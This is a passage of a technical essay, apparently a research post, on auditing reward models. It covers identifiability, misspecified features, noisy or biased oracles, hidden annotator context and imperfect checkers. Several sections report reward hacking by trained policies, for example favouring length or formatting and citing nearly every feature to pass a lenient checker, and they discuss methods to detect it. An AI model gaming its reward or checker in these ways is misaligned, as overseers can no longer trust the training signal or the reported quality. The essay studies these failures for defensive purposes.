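| Helpfulness, 1B | −778 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness, 8B | −1184 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

On these assumptions, −897 is a modest narrowing. The typical weight's standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.80, so about two thirds of its precision still comes from the prior and a third from the judgements.

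Bou and colleagues also conclude that rewards become more identifiable as models grow, because the total is lower for the 8-billion-parameter model. But that model has twice as many weights to add up, and its weights narrowed less on average. Narrowness also doesn't predict how well a reward works here. The 8-billion-parameter posteriors for toxicity and helpfulness are almost equally narrow, yet one reward separates texts well and the other poorly.

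### One round against five

Dividing up the evidence can't explain the gap between −196 and −897. The likely causes are fewer pairs or fewer fitting steps in the single round. Bou and colleagues don't report whether that round used all the pairs or only a fifth of them.

If the one-round run used a fifth of the pairs, the comparison shows only that five times as many pairs narrow a posterior more, which would be true of any method. The numbers fit this reading fairly well: under the same assumptions, one round raised the precision of the average weight by 0.10 and five rounds raised it by 0.55, about five and a half times as much. More data could also explain the better single-text AUROC after five rounds. The ratio of precision gains is only a hint, though, because it depends on the prior variance. With a prior variance of 10, for instance, the gains would be 1.00 and 1.45, a ratio of only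 about one and a half.

If the single round used all the pairs, at least one of the two fits probably hadn't converged. The log-determinant would then depend on how long the auditor ran the program, so two auditors with identical evidence could report very different amounts of ambiguity. On either reading, the experiment doesn't support the claim that working in rounds removes ambiguity. Fitting all the pairs in one round for 15,000 steps, the same total as the five rounds, would show which reading is right.

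### A low total with one weight unknown

The log-determinant is a sum, so a large fall in it doesn't show how the narrowing is spread across the weights. A total of −897 could mean that all 2,048 weights have a variance of 0.65, or that 100 weights have a variance of about 0.00013 and the other 1,948 still have their prior variance of 1. In the second case, the auditor has learned nothing about the other 1,948 features. If the weight that separates correctness from padding is among them, the audit can't answer the question that motivated it.

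The mean-field approximation makes the total look even lower because it drops the correlations between weights. In the quality-and-length example, one direction is completely unexplored, yet the log-determinant is −2.45 with the full covariance matrix and −3.68 with the mean-field variances. For a Gaussian posterior, the mean-field total is never higher than the true one.

It would be more useful to report the directions in which the posterior variance is still the largest share of the prior variance, using the full matrix. An auditor worried about a particular flaw can also compute the posterior uncertainty about one contrast, such as the reward gap between a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

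### Narrowing around a wrong reward

So far, we have assumed that the true reward is among the candidates. When it isn't, the posterior can still narrow. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that under certain conditions it concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth in KL divergence. These candidates predict the data best on average.

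Suppose an oracle's reward is highest for a 200-word answer and falls by one point for every 100 words above or below that. The auditor's reward has a single weight for length, so it can only favour longer answers or shorter ones. In 80% of the pairs, a 100-word answer is compared with a 200-word one, and in the other 20%, a 200-word answer is compared with a 300-word one. With α = 1, the oracle picks the longer answer 73% of the time in the first kind of pair and 27% in the second, or 64% overall. The weight that best predicts these choices is 0.57 points per 100 words.

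After 10,000 pairs, the posterior has a mean of about 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.02, which falls to 0.002 after a million pairs. The auditor would then be almost certain that the oracle prefers a 300-word answer to a 200-word one, when in fact it prefers the shorter one nearly three times in four. If the proportions of the two kinds of pair were reversed, the weight would be −0.57 with the same uncertainty. The value the posterior converges to therefore depends on the audit distribution as well as on the oracle.

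When the model is wrong, the width of the posterior is also no longer a reliable measure of uncertainty. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews the standard result that if the model is right, the posterior becomes a Gaussian around the truth as data accumulate, and its width correctly reflects how much can be learned from the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that a wrong model still gives an approximately Gaussian posterior, but its credible sets are no longer valid confidence sets. An interval that holds 95% of the posterior need not cover even the model's best approximation to the truth in 95% of repeated audits.

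Variational inference has the same problem. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that the variational posterior centres on the same closest value. All these results describe the limit as the amount of data goes to infinity. If the prior still supplies most of the precision for the average weight, an audit is far from that limit, and its posterior mean may reflect the prior more than the closest reward.

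An auditor can check for a wrong model by deliberately varying the mix of pairs between rounds. Suppose the first round contains 1,000 pairs of the shorter kind and the second contains 1,000 of the longer kind. After the first round, the posterior mean of the length weight is about 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.07. After both, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.045. The posterior has narrowed even though the second round contradicted the first, so the log-determinant would show only progress. But the mean has moved by 14 of the first round's standard deviations, which would be extremely improbable if one length weight could describe both kinds of pair. Rounds with the same mix of pairs would not have revealed this, because each would have pointed to the same wrong weight.

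## What if the reward depends on something the features leave out?

In the example of the 200-word answers, the auditor's reward included length but couldn't represent how the oracle's preferences depended on it. A reward can also depend on a property that the features leave out. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers a fixed encoder produces for a text. They write that the posterior's variance "directly quantifies the degree of non-identifiability", but this holds only among rewards of that form.

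### Two answers with the same features

Take the posterior from the quality-and-length example, and suppose the oracle also takes off five points when an answer cites a paper that doesn't exist. Two answers have the same quality and the same length, but one cites an invented paper. With α = 1, the oracle would choose the honest answer 99.3% of the time. The differences in quality and length are both zero, so

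mean gap = 0 × 0.997 + 0 × 0.997 = 0

variance of the gap = 0² × 0.543 + 0² × 0.543 + 2 × 0 × 0 × (−0.457) = 0

If two responses differ only in something the features leave out, the auditor predicts a 50% chance that the oracle prefers either one. The prediction has one bit of noise and zero epistemic uncertainty, as if the oracle had no preference and more labels would be wasted. Collecting labels on such pairs doesn't correct this, because every set of weights gives each label a probability of one half, so the normalized posterior doesn't change.

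The padded response in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 2.86, so the auditor could tell that the labels didn't cover it. Here the posterior has no spread, so the auditor gets no such warning. The auditor passes a reward model that ignores citations, because it matches the posterior exactly, and records an error in one that correctly takes off five points.

An auditor who suspects that the reward depends on a missing property can write 20 pairs of answers that differ only in that property and ask the oracle to judge them. If the property didn't matter, the chance of the oracle picking the same kind of answer all 20 times would be about two in a million. This test can't find a property the auditor hasn't thought of.

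*The Alignment Auditor* leaves the prompt out of its features, so the reward gap between "yes" and "no" is the same for every question. If "yes" is right for half of the questions, the best-fitting gap is zero, and more labels will narrow the posterior around zero, as if the oracle preferred neither answer.

### Properties that barely register

A language model's internal representation probably contains some trace of most properties, but the trace may be too faint to account for their effect on the reward. Suppose an invented citation shifts one feature by 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged, perhaps because the encoder averages over several hundred tokens. Lowering the reward by five points would require a weight of magnitude 500 on that feature, which a prior with a variance of 1 makes practically impossible.

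Even 10,000 labelled pairs that differ only in this way would not correct the estimate. The most probable weight would be about 40, which gives a gap of 0.4 points and a predicted 60% chance that the oracle picks the honest answer. The oracle actually picks it 99.3% of the time. The standard deviation of the gap would be only 0.01, so the posterior would be narrow but badly wrong.

The estimate is much better if the same citation shifts all 2,048 features of a small model by 0.01 each. Many small weights can then add up under the prior, and the same 10,000 labels give an estimated gap of 4.7 points, close to the true 5. This is a reason to keep the whole representation instead of a short list of features.

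### Learning the factors as well as the weights

Another option is to train the features on the judgements. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, treat the reward as a sum over latent factors, which are unobserved properties that the method has to discover. The method, BNRM, assumes that preferences arise as follows:

1. Each factor k has a global weight w_k, drawn from a Gamma distribution, which produces only positive numbers. All texts share these weights.
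2. Each answer has an activation a_k for each factor, also drawn from a Gamma distribution.
3. The reward of the answer is r = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_Kw_K.
4. A judge compares two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model.

A language model reads the prompt and the answer together, so the prompt is no longer left out. For each of 1,024 factors, it outputs the two parameters of a Weibull distribution (another distribution over positive numbers) that approximates the posterior of the factor's activation. One parameter can be exactly zero, which switches the factor off for that answer. The global weights have Weibull distributions too. Duan and colleagues train everything together, including the language model, by maximising a version of the ELBO.

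Both the factor activations for each answer and the global weights are meant to be sparse, meaning that most are zero or close to it. If each answer activates only a few factors, the factors should be easier to tell apart, and if only a few have substantial global weights, the reward should rely less on shortcuts.

The prior is unlikely to produce much of this sparsity. Duan and colleagues use a Gamma prior with mean 1 and only about 10% of its probability below 0.1, and they multiply the penalty for departing from it by 0.00001. That multiplier is roughly right for the global weights, because 40,000 training pairs share one penalty and 1/40,000 is 0.000025. But each answer has its own activations, so the penalty on them should not be scaled down. The sparsity therefore probably comes mostly from the switch-off mechanism, and the spread of the activations is not the posterior spread that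 Bayes' rule would give.

### Less correlation with length

RM-Bench, a benchmark of reward models, has a Hard subset in which the rejected answers are deliberately longer and better formatted than the preferred ones. Duan and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma-2B-it, a small open model, and measured the correlation between an answer's score and its length on that subset. The correlation was 0.488 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and 0.123 for BNRM.

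Accuracy on the same subset rose much less, from 33.6% to 36.3%. BNRM still gave the higher reward to the worse answer in nearly two thirds of the pairs, whereas guessing would be wrong in half. The worse answer in these pairs is the longer one, so a sound reward would probably correlate negatively with length. BNRM removed most of the positive correlation but must still be rewarding something else that the worse answers have, and formatting is an obvious candidate.

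The gains from training policies on BNRM are also smaller than the headline figures. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains over the starting models of 12.15 points for the first and 6.57 for the second, but the gains they list for the individual benchmarks average 7.47 and 0.17 points. Most of the 7.47 comes from a single benchmark of trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 32.64% to 71.99%.

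### Are the factors unique?

An auditor can interpret a factor only if a different training run would also produce it. Duan and colleagues argue that BNRM's factors are unique up to their order and scale, using a theorem about factoring non-negative matrices. As they state it, the theorem requires sparsity and a row of the weight matrix in which only one factor has a non-zero entry.

The theorem suits data such as documents, where each text supplies thousands of word counts. Here each text supplies only one number, its reward, so the weight matrix has one row. The condition would hold only if just one factor had nonzero weight, but the paper's examples include three factors with positive weights. With several weighted factors, many combinations of activations give the same reward, just as many pairs of weights fitted the labels in the quality-and-length example.

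Their bound on how badly the reward model can generalise has the same problem. It includes the term √s / μ_s, where s is the number of active factors and μ_s is the incoherence of the global weights. Incoherence usually measures how far any s entries are from being linear combinations of one another. When each entry is a single number, any two are multiples of each other, so with two or more active factors the incoherence is zero and the bound is infinite. BNRM may still generalise well, but the bound doesn't explain why.

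To test whether the factors recur, Duan and colleagues retrained BNRM with two other random seeds, a different language model and a different data set, then sorted the factors into seven families by meaning. In their table, four families appear in every setting: shallow answers, step-by-step guidance, safety refusals and unsafe compliance. The other three are each missing from at least one run, although Duan and colleagues write that all seven appear in every setting.

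The families also overlap. In one run, factor 823 appears under both safety refusals and unsafe compliance, which are opposite behaviours. In the run with a different language model, factor 146 appears under shallow answers, step-by-step guidance and unsafe compliance. When a factor can belong to several families, a match in every run is easier to find, so the matches are only modest evidence that the same factors recur.

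### What a factor's name describes

The names come from GPT-5. For each factor, Duan and colleagues gave it texts with high activations and asked for a short name, an explanation and a "polarity": reward, penalty or mixed. They describe three of the 20 factors with the largest global weights:

| Factor | GPT-5's description | Global weight | A text that activates it strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 343 | Safety misfires and low-quality replies | 0.0302 | A refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon |
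| 238 | Terse one-liners and refusals | 0.0293 | A sentence rewritten in alternating capitals |
| 491 | Step-by-step instructional writing | 0.0289 | An introduction to ice hockey, divided into sections |

The name of factor 343 suggests that the reward model has learned to penalize needless refusals. It can't do so through this factor, because activations and weights are never negative, so no factor can lower the reward. The balloon refusal had an activation of 0.97, so the factor raised its reward by about 0.03 points. A better answer may still score higher through other factors, but an auditor who relied on the name would get the direction of this factor's effect wrong. The prompt makes this mistake more likely by telling GPT-5 to infer the polarity from the examples and not from the weight alone.

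According to GPT-5's explanation, factor 491 captures instructional style, such as headings and numbered steps, more than correctness. It is among the most heavily weighted factors, which fits the poor accuracy on RM-Bench Hard.

Duan and colleagues don't report having human readers check the names. For a stricter test, the auditor could give a factor's name to a second reader, ask them to predict which new texts activate the factor, and compare the predictions with the actual activations, including on texts that GPT-5 never saw. The auditor could also edit one property of a text at a time and see whether the activation changes with it. For factor 343, that would mean changing a harmful request into a harmless one while keeping the refusal. If the activation stays the same, the factor responds to refusals in general, whatever its name.

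They do test how factors affect the ranking of answers. In 64.9% of test pairs, the activations alone already put the preferred answer ahead, and the global weights increased its lead. In another 25.5%, the "rectified" pairs, the weights suppressed factors that would have led to the wrong ranking. If both groups were ranked correctly, accuracy would be at least 90%, but the comparable BNRM model averages 72.5% over the four categories of that benchmark. Some of the rectified pairs must therefore have stayed wrong, unless the counts come from a different model.

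### Compressing the features

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, learn a compressed representation without trying to name its parts. Their method, InfoRM, looks for a representation S of the texts X that helps to predict the preference Y and otherwise contains as little as possible about X:

maximise I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

Here *I* stands for mutual information and β sets the strength of the compression. Mutual information is hard to compute, so training uses a bound instead. For each text, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 numbers. The program draws a value for each number, and a small network converts the values into a reward. The training objective is the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the preferred text, minus β times the KL divergence of each text's distribution from a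 standard Gaussian.

A number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has no penalty and contains no information about the text. If the encoder gives it a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for one text, the divergence is 2.3, which subtracts 0.23 from the objective when β is 0.1. The objective still increases if this change raises the predicted chance of the preferred text from 50% to 90%, which adds 0.59.

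The encoder therefore discards properties that don't help to predict the labels. Miao and colleagues regard these as irrelevant to human preference, but a shortcut such as length does help to predict the labels, so the objective doesn't directly push the encoder to drop it. Policies trained on InfoRM still wrote substantially shorter answers than policies trained on a standard reward model, so the compression seems to reduce this shortcut. It could also remove a property that affects the oracle's preferences but decides few of the labelled pairs, which would create a missing feature.

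InfoRM generalised somewhat better than standard reward models. Across four language models, its accuracy was 1.2 to 3.8 points higher on RewardBench, a general benchmark of reward models, and 0.4 to 1.2 points higher on RM-Bench.

### Outliers as a sign of exploitation

Miao and colleagues also use the compressed representation to detect exploitation. They compute it for answers the model gave before reinforcement learning and estimate the mean and covariance. They then measure the Mahalanobis distance from that mean to the representation of each answer the trained policy gives. If the original representations follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution. An answer counts as an outlier if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time under this distribution. They measure exploitation as the share of the policy's answers that are outliers.

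In tests with four language models and 15 data sets, the answers GPT-4 identified as exploitative were consistently far from the original distribution, while the policy's other answers stayed close to it. The share of outliers rose sharply late in training with a standard reward model. Stopping training at that point worked better than the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which suggests that the measure tracks real deterioration.

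The evidence for individual answers consists of plots, with no rates of missed or false detections. GPT-4 checked only for repetition, excessive caution and answers that stray from the question. These faults are easy to spot, so the tests don't show whether a fluent answer with an invented citation would be an outlier.

The threshold may also flag harmless changes. When 128 numbers represent each answer, an ordinary answer has a squared distance of about 128, and the 1% threshold is about 168. If training shifted every number by 0.56 standard deviations, about half of the answers would be outliers, whether the shift made them better or worse. Miao and colleagues also remove extreme answers before they apply the test, to bring the distribution closer to Gaussian. If the estimated spread shrinks as a result, more than 1% of ordinary answers will count as outliers.

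Audits that use fixed features may miss exploitative answers. In the internal representation of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploitative answers, and Miao and colleagues conclude that this correspondence is specific to the compressed representation. Bou and colleagues found irrelevant keywords using reward variance, which is almost the same as a distance in a fixed representation, so its success on keywords may not carry over to exploitation.

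Miao and colleagues prove that penalising their distance measure amounts to training on the most pessimistic plausible reward. The proof assumes a linear reward over a fixed encoder, as the audit does, whereas InfoRM's reward comes from a small neural network. If the encoder maps a property to zero, the pessimistic reward does not depend on that property either.

### Fixed or learned

Fixed features make the statistics easier to check because the auditor can compute the encoder's output once, fit the weights quickly and trace any change in the posterior to particular labels. Learned factors can pick up properties that a fixed encoder represents badly, and they may need fewer labels. With 1,000 comparisons, BNRM matched the RewardBench accuracy of an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000. The factors added only 1.3% to training time on a model with 8 billion parameters, but the auditor has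 to train the language model too, which took almost 12 hours in that run.

The uncertainty is harder to interpret when the features are learned. BNRM gives a distribution over the global weights, but that distribution is conditional on one trained network and doesn't account for other factors the network might have learned. InfoRM adds noise to each text's representation and learns a single function from representation to reward, so it provides no reward posterior. Duan and colleagues describe BNRM's uncertainty as calibrated, but their experiments measure accuracy, correlation with length and the quality of trained policies, not calibration.

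Learned factors also depend on the labels. If no pair's label depended on whether a citation was invented, nothing in training pushes the network to represent invented citations, though a fixed encoder might already represent them.

There is little direct evidence about how much accuracy an audit loses by keeping its features fixed. Duan and colleagues describe a baseline with a frozen language model, but their main results don't include it. Their closest experiment started from a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters. The main text says they fine-tuned the whole model, but the appendix says they changed only the final scoring layers. If the appendix is right, learning factors on top of fixed features raised accuracy on RewardBench from 93.1% to 93.6%. Those features came from a model already trained to predict preferences, so they may have contained most of what the benchmark tests.

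For an audit, I would start with fixed features, let the encoder read the prompt as well as the answer, and add a separate feature for each property that someone already suspects the reward depends on, such as length or whether the cited papers exist. The auditor can then train a reward model with learned factors on the same judgements and compare the two models on held-out judgements. If the learned factors predict the oracle clearly better, the fixed features are probably missing something, and the auditor can look for it in the pairs where the two models disagree. If they do equally well, both may still be missing a property that none of the judged pairs tested.

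## What happens when the oracle is wrong?

An audit treats the oracle's judgements as correct. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some mistakes, but it assumes the oracle rarely makes them unless two texts are close in reward. Real oracles also record the wrong answer by accident, share blind spots with the models they judge, and combine judgements from people who disagree.

### Labels flipped at random

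Suppose the oracle chooses as Bradley–Terry predicts, but a careless annotator records the opposite choice with probability ε, whatever the texts are. If p is the Bradley–Terry chance that the oracle prefers A, the chance of a label for A is

P(label for A) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If the oracle mislabels 10% of comparisons (ε = 0.1), it picks the higher-reward option at most 90% of the time, even when the preference should be certain. The plain model has no ε, so it can explain the wrong labels only by inferring a smaller gap between the two rewards. With α = 1, it infers a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, for such a pair, however large the true gap is.

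| True reward gap | Oracle prefers A | Labels for A | Gap the plain model infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 2.14 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 90.0% | 2.20 |

The labels preserve the order of the gaps but not their sizes. If the oracle deducts five points for each invented citation, the labels suggest a deduction of 2.14 points for one citation and 2.20 for two. A single weight can't fit both figures, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the oracle barely penalizes a second invented citation.

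Putting ε into the likelihood corrects this and limits the damage from any one label. With ε at 10%, every candidate reward assigns each label a probability between 10% and 90%, so no label can change the odds between two candidates by more than a factor of 9. Under the plain model, one flipped label on a pair with a true gap of 10 makes the correct candidate about 11,000 times less probable relative to a candidate that gives both items the same reward.

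Label flips also make each label less informative. At a flip rate of 10%, a label on two equally good texts gives the auditor 64% as much information about the gap between them as a clean label would, and a label on two texts three points apart gives only 24% as much.

To estimate ε, the auditor can mix in pairs where one response is clearly better, such as a correct answer and an unrelated text, and count the annotators' mistakes. The estimate applies to the other pairs only if annotators make mistakes at the same rate on every pair. If they make more mistakes on long technical answers, for example, a single flip rate won't describe their mistakes.

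### A bias that the reward model shares

In the quality-and-length example, suppose the right reward gives one point per unit of quality and nothing for length, but the oracle's judgements add half a point per unit of length. With enough varied pairs, the posterior converges on weights of 1 and 0.5, because these predict the labels best.

The auditor then checks two reward models on a padded response that is one unit worse than its rival and three units longer. The sound reward model scores it one point below the rival. The other has the oracle's bias and scores it half a point above. The posterior mean is also half a point above, with almost no spread, so the biased reward model passes and the sound one fails. More labels make the auditor more confident in this result, and held-out judgements from the same oracle are consistent with it.

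The risk is greatest when the oracle and the reward model have a common origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models used to grade other models' answers consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Some judges also greatly overstated the accuracy of models from their own provider. An auditor who checks a reward model against an oracle from the same family should expect the same problem.

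### People who want different things

Annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the users' income hidden context because it affects the judgements but the reward model never receives it as an input.

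Suppose 80% of users lose one point of value when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20% gain ten. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points. Only 20% of the labels favour mentioning it, though, because each label records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model turns that share into a reward gap of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning a comparison with the others. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for each answer. In an example with three answers, 60% of annotators value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0, B at 2 and C at 1.

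| Answer | Average value | Share of comparisons won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 1.4 | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 0.4 | 40% against A, none against B | 20% |

A has the highest average value and wins a majority of comparisons against each rival, but B has the highest Borda count. The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of the labels favour A. An auditor relying on this fit would wrongly flag a reward model that ranked A first. If the auditor showed annotators only A and B, the fit would rank A first, so the result also depends on the audit distribution.

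Annotators can exploit this. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people whose judgements train a reward model have this incentive to misreport their preferences, and people who serve as an oracle would have the same incentive.

They also prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited labels. Ordinary preference learning does rank them correctly when the disagreement follows the same distribution for every answer. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because one answer divides people and the other leaves them indifferent.

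Distributional preference learning, their remedy, shows where people disagree. The model outputs a distribution of scores for each text instead of a single score. In the simpler version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible. An answer that everyone finds mediocre beats nearly all poor answers and loses to nearly all excellent ones. An answer that half the annotators love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against both, and only a large σ can explain that record.

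Collecting more labels narrows a reward posterior, but this spread remains as long as people disagree. A wide score distribution is therefore a reason to find out who disagrees and why.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public data set in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They measured the share of the variation in scores that the texts explain, where a low share suggests hidden context. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. In a second version, which gives each text probabilities over a list of possible scores, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but a share of 0.53 came from the combined data in the first version and from the harmlessness data alone in the second, so an auditor needs an unmixed set for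 comparison.

The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of these prompts. The two distributional models did worse when judged by their mean scores (30.5% and 32.1%). Penalising answers for a wide distribution reduced these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. It lowered accuracy on helpfulness in only one of the two models, by two points.

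The method doesn't keep track of which users disagree. Suppose half of the users like answers A and B and the other half like only C. All three answers have the same distribution of scores, but a conversation with A and then B gives half of the users nothing they like, while one with B and then C gives every user an answer they like. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) instead search for a set of complete reward functions. They go through the labels in random order and discard the candidates that fail each label, unless all the remaining candidates fail it. Different orders favour different candidates, so the final set should include each group's reward function.

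The proof assumes labels without noise, so a flipped label could be mistaken for the view of a small group. An auditor who records which annotator gave each label can instead compute a posterior for each person or group. Comparisons can't determine how much each group should count, so the auditor still has to decide that.

### How reliable are the oracles in use?

Most non-human oracles imitate people, but Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and inconsistent across annotators. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used short reasoning questions with 100 human labels each. On some questions, the annotators split almost evenly among all three possible answers, so the "correct" label is just the one that slightly more people chose.

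Researchers replace people with a larger reward model mainly because of cost. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far a policy can optimise a reward model before true quality falls, which would have taken many human labels. They had a 6-billion-parameter reward model label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on the labels. As policies moved further from their starting point, the larger model's score first rose and then fell.

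Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that random Bradley–Terry noise in the labels doesn't change this relationship. This result covers only random errors. Both experiments treat the larger model as correct by definition, so neither shows whether it agrees with people. An auditor who uses such a model as the oracle also inherits its faults, and Fein and colleagues found faults in all five reward models they tested.

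A strong language model's accuracy as a judge varies with the subject. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 against reference labels. The three models' agreement with the labels averaged 92% on pairs from RewardBench but only 71% on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection about safety. Accuracy also depends on the information the judge is given. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tests seven open models as judges of whether an answer is correct, and finds high error rates when the same models don't have the reference answer.

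Adding a check to a simple reward can make reward hacking worse. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward checked for keywords from the reference answer, and another added a keyword check for visual evidence. On their smallest model, the extra check raised the rate of reward hacking from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear questions and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. Hacking fell when a strong vision-language model checked the evidence instead, but they tested that version on a different task, involving charts. Their oracle was also a language model, which they describe as a stand-in for human judgement and not a perfect truth.

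A classifier, such as the toxicity oracle of Bou and colleagues, normally gives the same text the same score, so its errors are systematic and repeated queries won't average them out. An exact checker makes no errors about the property it checks, but that property may not cover everything that matters.

### Measuring a checker against an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses an exact oracle to measure how a checker's errors affect training. The rules allow or block each of 124,416 situations, which are combinations of ten features such as the user's role and the tool requested. A 4-billion-parameter language model has to explain the decision by citing the features behind it. The exact oracle scores how well the cited features match the ones that determine the decision.

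The team degraded this oracle in seven ways and measured each version's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They then trained the same starting model for 150 steps on each version and scored the trained models with the exact oracle. The starting model scored 0.731. Two scores in a table entry come from two runs.

| Checker used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
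|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features suffice for the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

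An explanation can pass the checker for sufficient features by citing nearly every feature, and the trained models learned to do this. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision. On new rules, this checker gave one trained model a score of 0.940, while the model's true score fell to 0.667. The checker that tested only the decision gave almost every explanation full marks, because almost all of them contained the right decision. As a result, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

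Some errors did almost no harm. The checker with a missing rule often gave the wrong score but seldom reversed the order of two explanations, and training on it worked about as well as training on the exact oracle. The language-model judge also did well, but in only a single run. In that run, the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program did the rest.

For the same selection error, checkers that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that scored them too low. A generous checker can reward something a policy can easily produce more of, while a harsh one mostly wastes training. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, with a wide interval (1.0 to 10.5). The size of the damage did not replicate. The checker for sufficient features did 0.218 points of damage in the first implementation and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the second,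 and the team couldn't explain the difference. These results come from small models and one kind of task.

An auditor can measure a candidate oracle's selection error before training any policy. This requires texts whose true order the auditor already knows, such as a correct answer, the same answer with padding, and a version with one step wrong.

### Several imperfect judges

When nobody knows the right answers, we can still estimate several judges' error rates by comparing their answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for doing this with patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving accurate judges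 more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

Three judges are enough. Count a vote for the first text as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, and define a judge's skill as twice the accuracy minus one, so that an accuracy of 90% is a skill of 0.8. If the judges make their errors independently, and equally often whichever text is better, the average product of two judges' votes equals the product of their skills. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this to compute each skill from agreement alone:

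|a₁| = √(M₁₂ × M₁₃ / M₂₃)

Here a₁ is the first judge's skill and M₁₂ is the average product of the votes of judges 1 and 2. Judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time have skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%, which gives average products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula then gives √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8 for the first judge.

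Three good judges agree as often as three who are wrong just as reliably, so the auditor has to know that at least one is better than chance. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) studies judges whose error rate depends on which answer is true, and also finds that three informative judges are enough if the auditor knows whether one of them is better or worse than chance. The auditor can then put a separate flip rate for each judge into the likelihood. A label from a judge with a 10% flip rate can change the odds by a factor of up to 9, and one from a judge with a 30% rate by up to 2.3.

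All of this depends on the judges' errors being independent. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, but two of them always vote the same way. The formula treats all agreement as evidence of skill, so it estimates that those two are always right and that the third is right only 68% of the time.

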